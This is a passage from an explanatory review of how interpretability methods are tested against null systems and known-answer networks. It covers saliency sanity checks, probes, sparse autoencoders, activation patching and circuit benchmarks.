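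The maps from guided backpropagation and the related method Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed even when every layer was random. Grad-CAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The team also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. An edge detector, a filter that marks the outlines in any picture without using a network, produced very similar images.

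Some methods gave mixed results. One common method multiplies the gradient by the input. Adebayo and colleagues found that a bird was still recognisable in this method's maps after they had randomised many layers of a network, but the correlation with the original map fell to about zero once they took the signs of the scores into account. A small example helps to explain this. Suppose a network computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are pixels and the w's are weights. The gradient map is (w₁, w₂), which depends only on the weights. Multiplying it by the input gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the picture is a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0 and scores 0 whatever the weights are. The digit's pixels get scores of varying sign and size, so a viewer who ignores the signs will see a digit even if the weights are random.

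### What a changed map is worth

Researchers began to use these tests to rank methods. In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that this was a mistake. Guided backpropagation did badly in their randomisation tests too. But when they blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed several gradient methods that the randomisation tests favoured.

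They trace part of this disagreement to noise. A method scores well on the tests if its maps before and after randomisation look different. Two maps of random dots have almost nothing in common, so a method that drew random dots would get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their success.

Partial randomisation also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers filter out the grass around a golf ball, the upper layers can't respond to it, whether their weights are learned or random. A faithful map would leave the grass blank before and after randomisation, and the tests would penalise it for the similarity. Some networks also contain shortcuts that carry signals past a layer. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in one such network and found that its outputs still correlated with the original ones.

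This second argument does not justify a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests that such a map could be correct when a picture contains one object on a plain background, because a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object. The researchers therefore trained networks to label only one of two objects in each picture. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the labelled object, and its maps for a random network looked different. The pictures used in 2018 may therefore partly explain why it failed the earlier test. A null system makes a good test only if its correct explanation differs from that of the trained network.

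### Probes and film reviews

Other methods explain a network's activations instead of its inputs. A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, from the activations of one layer. If the probe is accurate, researchers often conclude that the network has learned to represent that property.

A probe trained on the activations of a random network can also be accurate. Suppose a review contains the word "awful". A random network turns the word into an arbitrary list of numbers, but it produces much the same list whenever the word appears. The probe can learn that this list goes with bad reviews, in which case all the learning has taken place in the probe.

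*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, repeats the salmon experiment on such a network. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, a widely studied language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews on IMDb. They then reduced each layer's activations to a set of components and tested whether each component correlated with the tone of the review. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the tone better than guessing.

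The correlations arise from running many tests, so a multiple-comparison correction should remove them, just as it removed the salmon's active voxels. But it can't remove a probe's success when the information really is in the activations, and collecting more reviews would only make that success more certain. To find out whether training contributed anything, the researchers had to compare trained networks with random ones. They did this for three tasks, using 100 random networks for each.

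| What the probe predicted | Trained network compared with guessing | Trained network compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer better, by a wide margin | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Coordinates of named places, from the language model Pythia-160M | Far better | Final layers significantly better |

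BERT may still have learned something about tone, despite the result in the first row. The experiment used only 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations over each one, which discards word order. BERT's advantage over the random networks also rose in the later layers, though it was not significant.

The importance of this comparison is clearer with the place names. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or part of a word, and passes it to the first layer. Using the embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% by the end of the network with random layers, and rose slightly with trained layers. The trained layers added some information, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

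### A p-value from random networks

The same paper proposes a test that works with almost any method. Researchers apply the method to the trained network and record a result, such as a probe's accuracy. They then apply it to B randomised copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1), which is the value the formula gives when no null result reaches the observed one.

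With B = 20, that value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% significance level. If one of the 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With B = 100, p is still slightly below 0.05, at 5/101, when four random networks do as well.

Twenty random networks are therefore enough for a single test, but a researcher who probes all 12 layers of BERT faces the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05 / 12, or about 0.0042, which no result could reach with fewer than 239 random networks.

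A significant result shows that training affected what the method measured, but several incompatible explanations may all do better on the trained network than on random ones, so the result does not show that the researchers' explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem, and notes that researchers have found circuits (small parts of a network that appear to carry out a task) in random networks.

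### Each null system asks a different question

Randomising every weight is only one way to make a null system. The paper lists several others, and each preserves something different.

| Null system | What stays the same | What a better result from the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The activations carry information about the labels |
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs | Training added something |
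| Layers random, embeddings kept | What the network learned about separate words | The trained layers added something |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the network | That block contributed to the result |
| Activations rotated at random | The information, but not which neurons carry it | The result depends on particular neurons |
| A partly trained network | What it had learned by then | Later training added something |

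A researcher who used only shuffled labels could report, with high statistical significance, that Pythia-160M "contains a map of the world". Keeping the embeddings and randomising the layers shows that the layers contributed little to this map. Both tests are valid, but a reader who knows only that a result "beat the null" can't tell which claim it supports. Researchers therefore need to name the null system they used, because an easy one will make almost any finding look impressive.

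### Sparse autoencoders in random networks

A probe can find only what researchers train it to look for. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to search a network without deciding in advance what to look for. They belong to the same family as the autoencoders that flagged fraudulent records, but instead of compressing the data they expand it. They rewrite a layer's activations as a sum

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

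Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learned and uses for every input. Each z is the strength of that direction in the current input, and nearly all the z's are zero. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each corresponds to one concept. Features would then be much easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages, or which words in them, activate the feature. The success rate of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

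In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to several randomised versions of each. In one version they redrew every weight but kept the average and spread of each set of weights. In another they kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained model new random numbers each time a word appeared, so that no word was represented consistently.

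The control scored close to chance, but the randomised networks often scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was clearest in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones.

Examples from the study show how this happened with random networks. One feature responded to the word "trainers", another to "papers" and another to "tasks". Such features are easy to label and predict. The labels could also make them sound more sophisticated than they were. One feature responded to the word "small" in all its strongest examples, but the language model described it as responding to adjectives of size and to things described by their size.

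Random layers can preserve these features because of how multiplication works. Suppose the embeddings are already a sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. A layer that multiplies x by a table of random weights W produces

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed but their strengths have not, so the output is still a sum of a few directions. This argument leaves out the simple rule that real layers also apply, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this structure and may strengthen it, but they do not claim to know which effect explains their main result.

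On this account, the autoencoders found structure that really was in the random networks' activations, and the mistake would be to conclude that the networks had learned it. Heap and colleagues also stress that their result does not rule out autoencoders finding something more in trained networks.

They looked for the difference by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different words. If pᵢ is the share that falls on word i, the spread, or entropy, is

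H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. Average entropy rose in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Some features of the trained networks had both high entropy and a high interpretability score. These are the best candidates for something the network learned, since a feature that responds to many words and still fits one description probably involves more than word recognition. High entropy alone is not enough, because the control with unstable words also had high entropy.

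### Randomising the tool instead of the network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. One version froze the directions at random values. Another froze the encoder, which decides which features are active. A third, "soft" version let the directions move during training but kept them near their random starting points.

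The table gives typical results for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The rows come from different autoencoder designs and settings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. A dash means the published text has no comparable average.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
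| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Recognising a concept from one feature (chance is 0.50) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Even the frozen directions match them at recognising concepts. Among tens of thousands of features, one will often correlate with a given concept by chance, as some of the salmon's voxels did with the photographs.

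The other close matches come mainly from the soft version, which is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one. A direction within this limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft version could still learn a lot. The frozen versions are the stricter test, and they did noticeably worse at reconstruction and at changing facts.

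The same study includes a known-answer test that does not depend on this argument. The team generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, as they are in real language models, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered three out of 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions that generated the data.

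Autoencoders trained repeatedly on the same real network can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, on the language model Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. The features could still help investigators find a hidden behaviour.

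### Why rejecting null systems is not enough

These results might suggest a simple policy of trusting any test that rejects null systems. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), published in October, shows why that would be too generous. It defines three rates:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of null candidates that a test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that it accepts.
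- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that pass an independent test of what the claim implies.

The first two are f and h in the formula for how often a method's reports are right. An example from physics shows why a test needs both. Physicists often accept a simplified description of a system if it predicts its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero meets this standard perfectly because it is always zero, but it contains no information about the system. This description passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. In another set of examples, the same test accepted 47 of 72 null descriptions, a null acceptance rate of 65%. Also requiring each description to preserve certain measurable quantities lowered the null acceptance rate to zero and kept the positive acceptance rate at 100%, with all 24 genuine descriptions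 accepted.

The third rate matters most for sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on two layers in each of two Pythia models. For each feature, they divided how often each word or part of a word came next when the feature was active by how often it appeared in the text overall. The word or part with the highest ratio became the feature's label, and they accepted the label if the ratio was above 4. They also tested four null features on each layer: a random direction, a real feature with its numbers scrambled, a real feature with noise added, and a feature that was almost never active. The labelling test rejected all 16 null features.

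The test was easy to pass. No null feature scored above 1.2, and the threshold was 4. The real features used to make the scrambled and noisy ones scored between 137 and 187. In an earlier run with a different definition of the label, one noisy feature had passed the threshold.

To test what the accepted labels implied, the researchers took the 150 highest-scoring features from each layer and ablated them one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution from the activations. If a feature helps the model predict "send", removing it should worsen the model's predictions of "send" more than its predictions of other words. They compared each feature with control features that were active about as often and as strongly but had other labels.

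Ablation supported the labels of 45% of the 405 features that could be tested, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The labels therefore carry information about what the features do, but more than half of those that had passed the labelling test failed this one. Another 191 features could not be tested because their words were too rare in the text set aside for ablation. Of these, 118 shared one label, the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in a single article and never in the ablation text.

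The share of labels that are true may be higher than 45%, because an ablation can miss a real effect if other features carry the same information, as may have happened with the neuron that tracked the tone of a text. To see how often their test missed effects, the researchers ablated directions that they had calculated to influence the labelled word. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these effects and supported the labels of 40% of the real features. Correcting for the missed 10% would raise the 40% only to about 44%, though ordinary features may have weaker effects that are easier to miss. In the larger model, many of the calculated directions had the opposite of the intended effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

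The researchers also ran the reverse intervention, switching features on where they were normally inactive. This supported 65% of the features, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. But this was not their planned main measure, and they ran no matched controls for it. They had also revised the ablation test after seeing its first results, which were 46% for the features and 7% for the controls. Counting the untestable features as failures would lower the 45% to 31%. The rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of test, but both versions of the ablation test showed a large gap between real features and controls.

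## Claims about circuits tested on networks built to a known program

The researchers who ablated features of the Pythia models had no record of what those features did. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a similar experiment on a machine that engineers understand completely. They took the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console, and disabled its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain injuries. Some transistors seemed to be devoted to a single video game, although the chip has no game-specific transistors.

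Researchers often say that certain parts of a neural network perform a certain task, and their evidence usually comes from the same kind of intervention. On networks built to a known program, the best methods do much better than chance but still rank many wrong connections above right ones. Several incompatible accounts of one network can also pass the same tests.

### The Donkey Kong transistors

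An earlier team had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and written a simulator accurate enough to run old games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. In each run they forced one of the 3,510 transistors to stay on, then checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
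| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.)

The simulator is deterministic, so there is little doubt that disabling any of the 186 transistors stopped one game and spared the other two. But it would be a mistake to call any of these transistors a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each serves a simple function, such as adding two digits, that any program can use. Suppose that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that has to carry a digit before it draws its first picture. Disabling a transistor that handles carrying would then stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop a fourth game that had to carry a digit before its first picture. The experiment shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor to start, but not that the transistor exists for Donkey Kong.

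The list of 186 also depends on the choice of games, the testing of only the start of each game, and the kind of damage. Forcing transistors off instead of on might have stopped different games. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as addition, because any failure would then have pointed to the parts that add.

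Recording the transistors without disturbing them was no more informative. Some transistors' activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. They accept that a processor differs from a brain in many ways. But most of the differences should make the processor easier to understand, so the failure of these methods on it is a bad sign for using them on anything more complicated.

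### Swapping activations between two runs

A circuit is the group of network parts that seem to perform a task, and it can include the connections between them. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, these parts are often attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

Many studies of circuits use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". To find the parts responsible, researchers use activation patching:

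1. They run the network on this clean sentence and record the activations of every part.
2. They run it on a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the apple, so that the right answer is "John".
3. They run the corrupted sentence again, but replace the activation of one part with the one recorded in the clean run.

The network gives every possible next word a score. If m is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", then

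recovery = (m after patching − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

Suppose m is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the researchers patch one attention head. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this head alone restores half of the difference between the runs.

The same formula can test a whole circuit. Researchers keep the clean activations inside the proposed circuit and replace everything outside it with corrupted ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for such methods, calls the result the circuit's faithfulness. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full network does. The value can be higher, because some parts of a network weaken its preference for the right answer and a circuit may leave them out. A circuit with a value of 3 would perform the task well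 but would be a poor description of the network.

The choice of corrupted sentence partly determines what the experiment measures. If the researchers replace a name with a random one instead of changing who gives the apple, they will find the parts that distinguish Mary from a stranger, which is a different task. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) adds that measuring probabilities instead of scores can change which parts seem most important. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other about how one mechanism works. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare.

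### When either of two parts is enough

Patching one part at a time can also mislead when parts do the same job. An OR gate turns its output on if either or both of its inputs are on, like a fraud detector that flags a transfer if it is foreign or made at night. When both inputs are on, switching off one doesn't change the output, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters.

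Starting from a run with both inputs off gives the opposite impression. An AND gate, which needs both inputs, reverses the pattern again.

| Gate | Switch A off when both inputs are on | Switch A on when both inputs are off |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Output stays on | Output turns on |
| AND | Output turns off | Output stays off |

Using both starting points would reveal the problem in this small case. In general, researchers would have to test combinations of parts. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups.

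*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this situation overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It argues that overdetermination is common in neural networks and is the main reason causal methods can support incompatible explanations.

Networks can also compensate for damage. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe experiments in which, after researchers ablated attention heads, later parts of the network made up for some of the loss. The amount of self-repair varied between inputs. A small effect from ablating a head may therefore mean that the head does little or that the rest of the network compensates well.

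Hu and colleagues point to similar results in animals. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region that mice use to plan movements, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the planning period. As with the OR gate, the first experiment alone would have suggested that neither side was needed.

An intervention can also make a part seem more necessary than it is. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate loss to the sudden disruption of other regions that receive its signals. The effect of an intervention therefore reflects both what the part contributes and how the rest of the system responds to the change.

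### Building networks with a known circuit

Researchers need networks whose circuits they already know to find out how often methods identify the right circuit. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows which part of the network carries out each step. Unlike trained networks, these networks have mostly zero weights and activations, and a method that works on them may succeed because of that.

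In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to follow the same steps as the compiled ones. During training, they ran the compiled network on one input but replaced an intermediate result with the corresponding result from a second input. They made the matching swap in the new network and penalised it if its output differed from the compiled network's.

This was not enough, because parts without an assigned step could still affect the output. If the program calculates 3x + 2, for example, the assigned part might respond correctly to every swap while two unassigned parts also influence the answer. The team therefore swapped activations in the unassigned parts as well and penalised any change in the output. They continued training until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 follow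 compiled programs and one follows a simplified circuit for the sentences about Mary and John.

The known answer is still slightly uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of parts outside the intended circuits with their averages, the outputs hardly changed. But when they set the activations to zero, some of these parts had large effects. In one network, half of them changed at least 75% of the outputs. The researchers accept that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that zeroing activations is widely considered unreliable because it can create states the network was never trained to handle.

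The older alternative was to score methods against circuits that people had worked out by hand. A well-known example is the circuit for the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Gupta and colleagues found that some parts of the model outside this circuit had larger effects than some parts inside it, so a method that disagreed with the published circuit might have been right.

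### Which methods recover the circuit

Gupta and colleagues tried five methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC did best. It works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and permanently removing those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once, which is much faster than making the patches. Its basic form did badly, but a version that averages gradients over several intermediate points did about as well as ACDC.

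Subnetwork probing learns which parts of a network it can switch off without harming the output. It had seemed about as good as ACDC when researchers judged both against hand-made circuits, but ACDC clearly beat it on the known circuits. However, Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were unusually small, perhaps because of the strict training, so subnetwork probing and other methods that rely on gradients may do better on ordinary networks.

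Mueller and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on one network with a known circuit for the Mary and John task. Each method ranked all the connections, and its score is the chance that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking should score about 0.5. The last column shows how far circuits of various sizes in GPT-2 Small were, on average, from a faithfulness of 1, so lower numbers are better.

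| Method | Ranking of the known circuit | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learning which connections to switch off | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, basic form | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Comparing activations without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |
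| Attribution patching of whole parts instead of connections | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact patching of each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

A score of 0.81 still leaves many errors. If 20 of 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, an average of about 186 of the other 980 (19%) would rank above a true connection. The differences among the better methods are also uncertain, because they come from a single network and even the random ranking was 0.06 away from its expected score.

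Exact patching, which the faster methods try to approximate, produced the circuits that best matched GPT-2's behaviour but the worst ranking of the known circuit. The results come from different networks, so they do not contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to treat a match in behaviour as proof that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching ranked the known circuit poorly because it is slow and they could give it fewer examples, or because it tests every connection separately. Having fewer examples seems insufficient as an explanation, since too little data would normally push a score towards 0.5. A score of 0.28 means that the true connections tended to come near the bottom of the list, and reversing the list would have raised the score to 0.72.

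ACDC avoids part of the second problem by making its removals permanent. After it removes one input of an OR gate, removing the other would change the output, so ACDC keeps that input.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same tests. One team averaged the rankings from several methods. Another dropped connections whose estimated effect switched between positive and negative when the team resampled the data. Both often matched or slightly improved on the earlier results for language models. On multiple-choice questions, averaging reduced the distance between the circuit's behaviour and that of one small model from 0.05 to 0.04. On the same task, dropping unstable connections left a distance of 0.45 for a larger model, compared with 0.09 for an older method. These results show some progress in reproducing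 what language models do. None of the new entries has a published score on the network with the known circuit, so it remains unclear whether the new methods are better at finding true connections.

Researchers are still adding known answers, though this is difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to train 30 more networks with the InterpBench procedure. Of these, 21 failed to reproduce their programs on new inputs, and another program did not compile in time, which left eight networks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of what 163 parts do in 84 known circuits, so researchers can also test whether AI agents explain the parts correctly.

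Gupta and colleagues regard their tiny networks as a minimum test. A failure is therefore strong evidence against a method, unless it comes from something peculiar to the test networks, such as their small gradients. It is harder to infer from a success that the method will work on language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes continuing doubts about whether results from artificial networks apply to naturally trained ones. It also reports that many published circuits in trained networks fail strict tests of whether the circuit is sufficient for the task and whether all of it is necessary. These circuits looked better at first partly because researchers often kept every connection leaving a chosen part, including connections their method had not selected.

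### Many correct answers for one small network

These benchmarks treat one circuit as the right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

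They tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. Many different circuits calculated XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons also had several consistent interpretations as logic gates.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Mueller and colleagues illustrate the usual test with addition. Suppose a language model is working out 17 + 25, and researchers think they have found the activations that record whether to carry a one. They replace those activations with the ones from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If they are right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. For the carried digit in Llama 3.1 8B, the best method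 in *MIB* averaged 54% across the layers and reached 65% in the best layer.

Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms on their XOR network, and both scored 100%, each in several places. There are many ways to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check separately for "A without B" and "B without A". Since both algorithms got a perfect score, the score can't show which of them the network uses.

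XOR has only four possible inputs, which may make it unusually easy for different circuits to agree. Larger tasks rule out more candidate circuits, but larger networks contain far more of them, too many to check them all. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary. Any explanation that works is enough for someone who only wants to predict or change the network's behaviour, but learning how the network really does the task requires stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence.

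### A translation that can fit any algorithm

To look for an algorithm in a network, researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps, which pick out directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under fairly weak assumptions.

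The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has activations that produce it. A flexible enough translation can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm on it, and choose activations that produce the desired answer. The translation supplies the algorithm, much as a probe can learn to recognise the tone of film reviews from a network that has learned nothing.

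Sutter and colleagues confirmed this experimentally. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task using language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to do the task. Comparing the result with random networks, as in the p-value test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, would expose the problem.

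Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but it may miss information that networks store nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that they sometimes do. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They did find that models trained for longer needed simpler translations to reach a perfect score, so a translation's complexity may be informative about the model even when its accuracy is not.

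### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Linear translations have their own problem, which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called an interpretability illusion in 2023. Suppose a network turns its input into three activations. The first and third equal the input, and the second is always zero. The network computes its output as twice the second activation plus the third, without using the first, so the output equals the input.

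A researcher patches the average of the first two activations and leaves their difference unchanged. This is a linear patch because it changes the activations along a single direction.

| Run | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the average patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The average of the first two activations is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second. Raising the first run's average to 2.5 without changing the difference gives activations of 3 and 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third activation is the one that carries the input to the output, and the patch does not change it. The patch still has exactly the effect that the researcher would expect if the average carried the input, because the first activation supplied the right information and the second, which normally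 does nothing, passed it on.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed the main method under criticism, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find sensible. They attributed the illusions that Makelov's team had found in real language models to how the team had trained and evaluated its patches. Their reply does not undermine the example with three activations, whose arithmetic anyone can check. The two groups disagree about how often something similar happens in practice. The success of a patch can't settle this, because it looks the same whether or not the patch produces an illusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, treat the original criticism as evidence that a high score can accompany a wrong claim about the cause.

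### States that a network never enters

In the patched run, the second activation was 2, although it is zero for every real input. Researchers had hoped to avoid such impossible states by patching in activations from real runs instead of zeros or random numbers. Mueller and colleagues explain that each part then takes only values it has on some real input. But those values can still be combined in a way that no real input produces, just as fraud explanations create domestic transfers in foreign currency.

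Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily combining activations from different natural states can produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose a layer has two activations and its natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge. Taking the first activation from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They proved that for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes, enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside the natural range.

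They also examined three common kinds of intervention in trained networks, including one that replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Each produced activations noticeably different from the natural ones. The difference is harmless if the later layers ignore it, so it does not by itself make the conclusions of such studies false. But if the unnatural state activates a normally inactive pathway, the output may match the researcher's prediction for a reason unrelated to the proposed mechanism. A change may also stay hidden until the network receives a different input.

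As a first step, Grant and colleagues propose training the translation between activations and variables with an added penalty to keep patched states close to natural ones. On a language model with seven billion weights, the penalty reduced the divergence between patched and natural states without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. Staying close to natural states makes a patch less likely to activate an unused pathway, but it does not help with an OR gate, whose redundant inputs are both natural.

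### Proposals to state the assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that authors should state such assumptions openly. They list three for activation patching: the chosen parts account for all the relevant pathways, the patch activates no dormant pathways, and the measured output reflects the property the claim is about. They audited ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods.

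| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state the assumptions behind its causal claims? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could refute them? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a good score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Both papers in the last column were mainly about the failures of existing methods, and one was by Makelov's team. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person rated them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. A second audit, with two raters and 30 papers, also found no section devoted to assumptions, but the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. They agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging how fully each disclosed its assumptions.

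Lin and Liu's proposal does not depend on the audits, which are weak evidence. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain why the experiment supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly asks researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer and to report its remaining errors and uncertainty. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people can attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to published work as they arise. Such a platform might have exposed the conflict between the two peer-reviewed papers sooner.

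Hu and colleagues ask researchers to say what operation a part performs, then predict which later activations should change when they disturb it and which should stay the same. Such predictions are harder to fake than a list of assumptions, which authors could easily copy into every paper whether or not the assumptions are true. Someone who believed that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong would have to predict that every other game could start without it. Someone who believed that the transistor handled carrying would predict wrong sums whenever a program carries a digit and correct sums otherwise.

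## Language models with planted behaviours and with natural ones

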